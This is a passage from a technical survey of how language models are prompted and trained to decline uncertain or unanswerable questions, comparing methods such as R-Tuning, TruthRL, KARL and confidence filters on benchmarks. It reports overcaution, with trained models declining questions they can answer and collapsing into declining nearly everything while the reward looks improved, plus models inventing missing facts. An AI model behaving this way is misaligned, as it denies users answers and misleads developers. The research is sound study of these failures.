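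An operator who can only change the prompt can still tune the stated threshold on held-out questions, like any other threshold. This works even if the prompt has to state 95% to get answers that are right 80% of the time. The bounds and corrections for testing several thresholds also apply, and the operator needs to test again if the model or the prompt's wording changes.

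## Training a model to decline

A threshold stated in the prompt is limited by the model's existing ability to estimate its uncertainty, but training can change the model itself. A developer can show the model examples of when to decline, or reward it for declining when its answer would have been wrong.

### Labelling what the model gets wrong

R-Tuning, published in 2024, is the best-known early method. The developer asks the model a set of training questions, relabels the ones it gets wrong, and trains the model on the new labels. In one version, the new label is "I don't know". In another, it is the correct answer followed by "I am unsure", and the developer later counts any answer marked "unsure" as an abstention.

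R-Tuning tends to make models decline far too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) applied it to two small open models using Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches. Llama-3.1-8B went from declining 6.0% of the NQ test questions to declining 56.8%, and its share of correct answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. Qwen2.5-7B ended up declining 87.4%. Llama also got worse on questions outside the training material. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its share of correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and it declined 87.8% of the questions.

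Outdated labels may be part of the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the labels describe the version of the model that the developer tested, and that training changes the model.

### Rewards of 1, 0 and −1

Reinforcement learning needs no labels of this kind. The model writes several replies to each training question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

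*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rewards set a threshold for answering. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering beats declining when p is above 50%. This matches the break-even rule for an error penalty of 1. If declining earns r points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + r) / 2, so a developer should be able to make a model more or less cautious by changing r.

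In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried training two small models to decline, using MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B correct | Granite wrong | Granite declined | Qwen-3-4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
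| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41.0% |

Never declining is correct in the first row, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Granite's later behaviour is harder to defend, because its rate of declining jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward rose by a quarter of a point. A developer who wanted a rate in between would have had to search for the right reward. Qwen, which could answer more of the questions correctly, changed more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

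Zhang and colleagues found that the abstention reward gave almost no control over how often a model answered. They trained three models on three sets of factual questions with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, for which the break-even confidence is 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when the abstention reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, but raising it further to 0 made little difference.

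The same rewards can produce models that decline at very different rates. With TruthRL's rewards and training questions from NQ, Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.6% of the test questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 22.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 83.0% and 49.4%. The two teams trained on different numbers of questions, among other differences, and these differences evidently affected how often the models declined more than the intended threshold did.

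### When the training signal disappears

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that reply more or less likely. The advantage therefore measures only how a reply compares with the others in its group, which causes problems in several kinds of group.

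Suppose first that every reply is an answer, with rewards scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, where t is the threshold. Take a group of four with one right answer. At t = 65%, the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65 and their average is −0.40, so the advantages are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. At t = 85%, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85 and their average is −0.60, but the advantages are the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by Juan Terven and colleagues, gives the general reason. Raising the threshold lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. Training still favours right answers over wrong ones, but the threshold has no effect.

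A model that never declines may therefore never learn to decline. Granite declined only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems even when the prompt offered the option, and none after Jha and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning, but first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", so that it would produce abstentions that reinforcement learning could reward. The model declined 39% of the problems, and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, though its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

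If every reply to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. If this happens on every question, further training on these rewards cannot get the model to answer again.

Groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions push the model towards abstaining, since the abstentions always score above the group's average. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, such groups were the most common kind among those that influence abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation then hides how much worse a wrong answer scores than an abstention. With one abstention and three wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is 1.73 whether an error loses 1 point or 9. It is also 1.73 whether declining earns 0 or −0.9, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues saw coverage drop abruptly once and then barely change.

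The size of the reward still matters in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Multiple-choice questions may produce more of these mixed groups because guesses are often right, which could explain why the reward had more effect in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

### Collapse into declining everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how a model can come to decline questions it is able to answer. Their explanation requires that answering every training question would lose points on average, that the model can decline during training, and that its choice between answering and declining depends on largely the same internal signal for every question. Training on hard questions then makes the model less likely to answer easy questions as well as hard ones.

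The KL penalty, which developers usually add to keep a model close to the original, doesn't stop it from declining nearly everything here. The probability of answering is σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training adjusts. The effect of the rewards on v and the effect of the penalty on v both contain the slope of this curve, σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), as a factor. The slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both effects are very small by the time the model declines nearly everything. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because a model that declines loses no points, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

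Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In paired runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though not on every question.

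Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the threshold above which training favours answering. Once a model answers so rarely that a group of G replies contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the error penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. With an error penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so training encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

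TruthRL's published results show no such collapse, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. Its error penalty is 1, for which 50% is the correct threshold anyway, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering them all would have earned points. On NQ, which is harder, Llama-3.1-8B gives more wrong answers than right ones. When Gao and colleagues trained the model on NQ with TruthRL's rewards and a batch size of 64, it soon declined every question. With larger batches, it avoided complete collapse but still lost accuracy early in training.

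Che and colleagues' remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and the operator applies the threshold afterwards. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best when c matches the true probability of being right. The weight α has to be above 1. With the squared term alone, a model that was right 30% of the time and said so could raise its reward by answering wrongly every time and reporting a confidence of zero.

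With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. Both models' confidence came from a probe on their activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the remedy works when a model has to state its confidence in words. The researchers had also built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

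### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but change when it is rewarded. Their method, KARL, checks whether any reply in the group is correct. If one is, the model evidently can answer the question, so abstentions and wrong answers both receive −1. If none is, abstentions receive 1. When the other seven replies in a group of eight are all answers, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the chance of being right is below about 20%, compared with 50% for TruthRL.

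Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and the other half give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, so that wrong answers don't push the model toward abstaining. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. When the first stage instead rewarded only correct answers for every question, the model stopped declining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

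The table shows results on NQ.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
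| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.3% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL gives many more correct answers than TruthRL. Its net score is higher with Llama but lower with Qwen. At an error penalty of 3, TruthRL is better with both models. On three other datasets, KARL has the higher net score with both models, so it is usually an improvement for someone who weighs errors and correct answers equally.

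Gao and colleagues report a larger advantage because they use a different measure. Their reliability score simplifies to T + U(1 − U), where T is the share of questions the model answers correctly and U is the share it declines. The second term is largest when the model declines half the questions, regardless of which half. KARL's Qwen model declined 49.5% of questions and scored 51.3%, almost twice TruthRL's 26.0%.

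TIAR also adapts to the question, but it keeps TruthRL's threshold of 50%. Pan and colleagues add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of a group's answers that are right. Abstentions gain 0.5 if a quarter of the answers are right and lose 0.5 if three quarters are. The researchers add this term after the algorithm has calculated the advantages, because changing the reward itself would have raised the group's average on hard questions and weakened the signal from the few right answers.

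TIAR's gains are small. Pan and colleagues report that it has the best balance of justified and unjustified abstentions in five of six categories. But when they show results for one dataset from each category, TIAR is clearly first on only one of the six with Llama and two with Qwen. It beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is little better than chance, and each result comes from a single training run. The benchmark mostly tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. A method called Abstain-R1 also aims to make models do this.

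In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme failure of a fixed reward for declining. They trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When declining earned nothing, the model got 49.3% right. When declining earned 0.05 points, which should make it worthwhile only below 5% confidence, the model declined 99.9% of the questions. Searching takes many steps and declining takes one, so the model learned to decline before it learned to search well.

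Training the model first on 5,000 worked examples prevented the collapse. The researchers also set a separate reward for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly, and lowered the reward whenever the model declined more than expected. With both changes, the model declined 19.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

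### Training on many stated thresholds

A model trained with one set of rewards learns one threshold for answering, so an operator with a different error penalty would need another model. Developers can instead vary the threshold during training and state it in the prompt, though the model may not learn to follow it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a ByteDance study first released in December 2025. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt, and gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t / (1 − t) for an error. But the trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too much even when the threshold was zero. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds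 at once.

They turned to stated confidence instead. The model always answers and gives a probability that the answer is right, and a program withholds the answer if the probability is below the threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives the same formula as Che and colleagues' with α = 1, apart from a constant. After this training, withholding doubtful answers improved the model's ratio of right to wrong answers on hard mathematics problems by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. These figures measure how much each model gains from abstaining and don't show which one makes fewer errors. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration was about as good as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

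In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues, another ByteDance team, trained a model that does follow stated thresholds and traced the earlier failure to the division by the standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards. A group with only one gives no training signal. In a group with two, the division removes the size of the penalty, the only thing in the rewards that distinguished a 10% threshold from a 90% one.

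They stopped dividing, but then questions with high thresholds dominated training and made it unstable, because the penalty for an error, t / (1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%. To fix this, He and colleagues multiplied all three rewards by the same factor, (1 − t)^b, which leaves the break-even point unchanged, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. At a 90% threshold, the penalty for an error falls from 9 points at the start of training to 0.9 at the end, and the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 point to 0.1. With b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds, and with b fixed at 0, the rate of declining swung sharply during training.

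On average across eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of the questions at a stated threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. Results also differed widely between subjects. The table shows some results for a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on the answers given fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%. At a threshold of t, the score gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

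| Benchmark | Correct when it must answer | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0 points | 0.504 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 0 points | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 66.6% | 0.9 points | 0.258 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 7.2 points | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 20.9 points | −0.015 |
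| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 36.8 points | −0.132 |

The model was trained on mathematics and HotpotQA, and it met its thresholds on similar material. On obscure facts, it kept answering when it should have declined, and it would have done better by declining everything. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these failures, because the model could solve only about a quarter of the AIME problems and still met its thresholds there.

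He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and leaves a program to apply the threshold. With all questions pooled, the larger model had a higher average score with the new method than with RLCR (0.261 against 0.236), but the smaller model had a lower one (0.214 against 0.235). The new method allows finer adjustment, because its rate of declining changed fairly smoothly as the threshold rose 1 point at a time, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points.

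### Training compared with filtering

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to decline with training a separate component to withhold the model's answers. They tested Qwen3-14B at two stated thresholds, 65% and 85%, that it hadn't seen in training. They used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of NQ in which the model gets no source text.

The basic filter uses P(True), the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right, rescaled on 500 held-out TriviaQA questions. The selector is a small addition to the same model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right. The researchers rescaled its output on the same 500 questions. Both methods score the same draft answers. For the reinforcement-learning versions, the researchers varied the number of replies they compared, the thresholds each question appeared with, and whether the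 error penalty followed the stated threshold. The table omits two of the four versions. Scores are points per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
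| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty follows threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Rescaled self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Declining everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the self-check and made fewer errors. The difference in score was 1.8 points (99% interval, 1.0 to 2.6) and appeared in all three training runs. Most of the extra coverage came from the 85% threshold, where the self-check let through two of 2,000 answers (0.1%) and the selector let through 20.9%. At the 65% threshold, both answered about the same share of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the self-check.

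The gain came from a better ranking. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the self-check. When the researchers used the same 8,000 graded answers only to rescale the self-check, the score didn't improve.

The comparisons among the reinforcement-learning versions were inconclusive. Making the penalty follow the threshold raised the average score by 3.6 points, but the score rose in two training runs and fell in one, and the 99% interval runs from −2.2 to 8.4. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about 2 points, whether the penalty followed the threshold or stayed fixed.

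Results from He and colleagues suggest one reason for this weak response. Terven and colleagues had already stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but their rewards of 1 − t and −t correspond to b = 1, the fixed setting with which He and colleagues' model also failed to tell thresholds apart. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and took 1.9 hours for three runs, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours. The experiment therefore shows what was practical on one machine, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to decline.

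On NQ-Open every system scored below zero. The selector scored higher than the self-check on average, but declining every question would have scored higher than either. The selector still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648 for the self-check. But the researchers had matched its scores to probabilities on TriviaQA and left that mapping unchanged, and it did not hold on NQ-Open.

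Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. The automatic grader required an exact match with a listed answer after minor clean-up. Terven and colleagues audited 150 replies, using labels that ChatGPT proposed and one person reviewed. They found that of the 62 replies the grader had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. They confirmed all 64 replies marked right and all 24 abstentions.

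The researchers had chosen the replies to cover different combinations of grades and decisions, so these numbers don't give the grader's overall error rate. With the corrected labels, the selector's lead on TriviaQA was still 1.8 points. Its score on NQ-Open rose from −1.2 to −0.4 (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), so it could be better or worse than declining everything. Most replies kept their original grades, and the selector had been trained on labels with the same fault.

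### Better answers or better abstentions

Training a model to decline also changes how well it answers, and a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. Zhang and colleagues, who had varied TruthRL's reward, separated them by comparing systems at the same coverage. At coverage C, selective risk equals

R₀ / C − A − D × (1 − C) / C,

where R₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of the declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

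On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The original model, filtered by semantic entropy to the same coverage, got 22.1% wrong. D was almost the same, at 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for the filter. The whole advantage came from A, which was 6.1 points for TruthRL and zero for the filter, since a filter can't change an answer. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. A weaker filter, the average log-probability of the answer, scored 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL with that filter alone would have made TruthRL look much better at choosing what to decline.

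This led Zhang and colleagues to propose TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The developer trains the model only to answer correctly, then withholds answers that get a low score from a separate confidence measure, such as a probe on the trained model's activations. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a variant of TruthRL that adjusts the advantage of abstentions during training. The table gives average selective risk over the nine combinations. In each row, both filtered systems answer as many questions as the model trained to decline.

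| Method compared | Model trained to decline | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL came closer to matching TAPS. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. The average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. TAPS has a more dependable advantage in control, because an operator can change its threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even with retraining.

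Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but in Llama-3.1-8B it often made the model's own confidence signals, such as log-probability and semantic entropy, much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to refit its confidence score and choose a new threshold.

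Zhang and colleagues matched coverage by taking the highest-scoring answers in the test set, which an operator can't do in advance. They also trained and tested each system on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether TAPS would avoid the problem that Terven and colleagues' selector had on NQ-Open.

An operator can also add a filter to a model that already declines. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL. On NQ and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage but worse near TruthRL's own coverage. The combination can't exceed that coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

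## Questions that have no answer

Researchers used answerable questions to choose most of the thresholds described so far. A model can also be confident when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which is by Mark Twain. The small model OLMo 7B replied that Orwell began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

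A threshold stops such a reply only if the model's confidence in it is low. Suppose the system from the first section keeps its 75% threshold, at which it answers 60 of 100 answerable questions and gets 6 wrong. Users now also ask 50 questions with false premises, and the draft answers to 30 of them clear the threshold. All 30 are wrong, so the system's selective risk rises from 10% to 40%, although it treats answerable questions as before. A statistical guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only questions like those in the calibration set.

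### Confidence in an answer and whether one exists

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026), Benedikt Wagner tested how well confidence separates these cases. Wagner gave five open models questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer. Four models got 150 questions of each kind, and the fifth got 120.

For each question, Wagner recorded two measures of confidence (the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the model's uncertainty about the first token) and the activations just before the model began to answer. Wagner then trained small classifiers on each type of data. The table shows the classifiers' AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

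| Model | Confidence: right or wrong | Confidence: answerable or not | Activations: right or wrong | Activations: answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Confidence was usually a good guide to whether an answer was right, but it didn't reliably show whether the question had an answer. On average, the models were about as confident in their answers to unanswerable questions as in their wrong answers to answerable ones. The answerability probe was better at detecting unanswerable questions, but it gave similar scores to answerable questions whether the model got them right or wrong. However, a separate probe on the same activations could predict correctness, especially in the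 larger models.

The near-perfect scores in the last column are partly due to the benchmark. SelfAware's unanswerable questions cover different subjects from its answerable ones, and a classifier based only on which words a question contained scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, using 500 with false premises and 500 without.

| Method on CREPE | AUROC across the five models |
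|---|---|
| Classifier trained on confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model checks its own answer | 0.54–0.58 |
| Model says whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model says whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| Probe on activations | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe still did best, but its score of 0.7 is far below 0.98. An operator who saw only the SelfAware result would greatly overestimate how well the probe detects false premises in real questions.

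### Telling the model to challenge false premises

An operator could instead tell the model to point out any false assumption. Wagner tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Without the instruction, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. With it, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction made it challenge more premises without making it better at identifying the false ones.

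Llama's challenges were justified more often when the probe was used to choose which questions got the instruction. When 35% of questions got it, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The paper describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but with equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of challenges that were justified rose only from 56% to 75%. In the full CREPE test set, where about a quarter of the questions have false premises, that share would rise from about 30% to 50%.

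### What a combined score hides

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, an early benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. A system reads a paragraph and either answers a question from it or abstains. Paid workers wrote more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty but doesn't name it, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph also mentions. When systems wrongly answered such questions, they gave the tempting answer about half the time.

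A system earns full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question. On an answerable question, it earns marks for the words its answer shares with the correct one. Because 48.9% of the test questions are unanswerable, a system that always abstains scores 48.9. The best system in 2018 scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. A system could score about 66.3 by getting 80 on answerable questions and 52 on unanswerable ones, or by getting 50 on answerable questions and 83 on unanswerable ones. The first system would be much more useful to someone whose questions nearly all have answers.

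The share of unanswerable questions also affects the choice of threshold. A third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of its test questions, so Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned each system's threshold on a development set with the same mix as the test set. This worked slightly better than using the system's most probable choice.

The ranking of recent models can change with the share of questions that have no right answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the right option and once with a wrong option replacing it, and models could abstain on both versions. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of good responses (right answers and correct abstentions) if 10%, 50% or 80% of the questions had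 no right option. Those columns and the rates of correct answers are calculated from the published results, so they are approximate.

| System | Right option present: correct | Right option present: declined | Right option removed: declined | 10% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 52 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45 | 46 | 46 |
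| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 38 | 54 | 66 |
| Declining everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 50 | 80 |

When 10% of the questions have no answer, Sol scores highest. Astra leads at 50%, and a system that declines every question leads at 80%. Wilcox and colleagues used the 50% mix, at which declining every question would beat seven of the eight models. Astra scores well there mostly because it declines often, whether or not a question has an answer. Removing the right option raised its rate of declining by only 11 percentage points, though that was the largest increase of any model.

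Many of Astra's abstentions on the original questions may have been justified, because it gave a wrong answer about 3% of the time, compared with about 42% for Sol. With an error penalty of 1, Astra would have the higher net score even on those questions alone. No expert reviewed the questions, so some of the errors may come from the benchmark rather than the models.

Reporting results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately avoids these problems. If a report gives the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, along with the usual percentages for answerable ones, readers can calculate a combined score for whatever mix their own users send.

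*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested how often models answer questions whose right answers have been removed. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by 42 percentage points on this measure but by only 0.3 points in accuracy. Adding an explicit "none" option made every model answer fewer of these questions, but ten of eleven models also wrongly declined more questions that did have a right answer.

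### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench covers more reasons for abstaining than SQuAD 2.0. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, depend on recent events, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. They kept the original problems too, so a model can't do well by declining everything.

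A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention was broader than saying "I don't know" and included clarifying questions, corrections to a question's premise, and answers with enough caveats.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Average recall was 69% for GPT-4o, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 66% for OpenAI's o1. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion, so size made almost no difference. Recall varied much more between datasets, from nearly 100% on questions about unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details.

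Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. It was close to 100% on most datasets, so these models rarely declined answerable questions. But precision also depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. A model that declines 70% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones has a precision of 88% when half the questions are unanswerable, and 44% when one in ten is. Declining an answerable question also lowers precision, even if the model would have got it wrong.

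Training models to reason before answering made them abstain less. The table compares two reasoning models with the models they were built from.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left recall unchanged or lower. One problem was to find how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but it left out the ladder's length. s1.1 identified the missing length, tried several values and then chose one of the listed speeds anyway.

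A longer system prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. It instructed models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or contained a false assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt makes models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

### Newer reasoning models

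The models in the original AbstentionBench tests are now old, but later studies have used parts of the benchmark. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions from AbstentionBench and a set of mathematics problems with missing facts. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
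|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 0% | 47.8% |
| With a two-sentence instruction | 90.0% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Trained on one problem | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

The instruction told the model to answer if the given information was enough and to abstain otherwise. It worked much better here than the instruction to challenge false premises did on CREPE. A missing number in a mathematics problem is probably easier to notice than a mistaken belief in a Reddit question. The smaller Qwen3-4B often noticed that a fact was missing, but in more than two cases out of five it then made up the fact and answered.

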